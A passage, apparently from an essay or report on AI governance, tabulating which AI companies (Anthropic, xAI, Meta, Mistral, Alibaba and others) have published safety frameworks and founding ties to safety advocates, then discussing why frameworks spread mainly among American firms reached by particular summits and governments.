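| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Development and release | Delaney and colleagues; Strauss and colleagues |
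| xAI | Yes, through Musk | Yes | Release only | Neither |
| Meta | None known | Yes | Development and release | Strauss and colleagues |
| Microsoft | None known, but invested in OpenAI | Yes | Development and release | Strauss and colleagues |
| Amazon | None known, but invested in Anthropic | Yes | Release only | Neither |
| Mistral | None known | No, despite the Seoul pledge | None | Neither |
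| Moonshot | None known | No | None | Neither |
| Alibaba | None known | No | None | Neither |

All four companies in the table with founding ties had published a framework, as had three of the six without them. Those three are large American companies, and two of them have invested in a company with founding ties. The third, Meta, has not, and its framework does not cover loss of control.

The three companies without a framework may still do safety work. Moonshot and Alibaba are subject to the Chinese government's rules on AI, and a company can test its models carefully without publishing a policy in the format METR proposed. The lack of frameworks at these companies is weak evidence against frameworks, and better evidence that the idea spread through particular summits and governments and reached few companies outside their reach.
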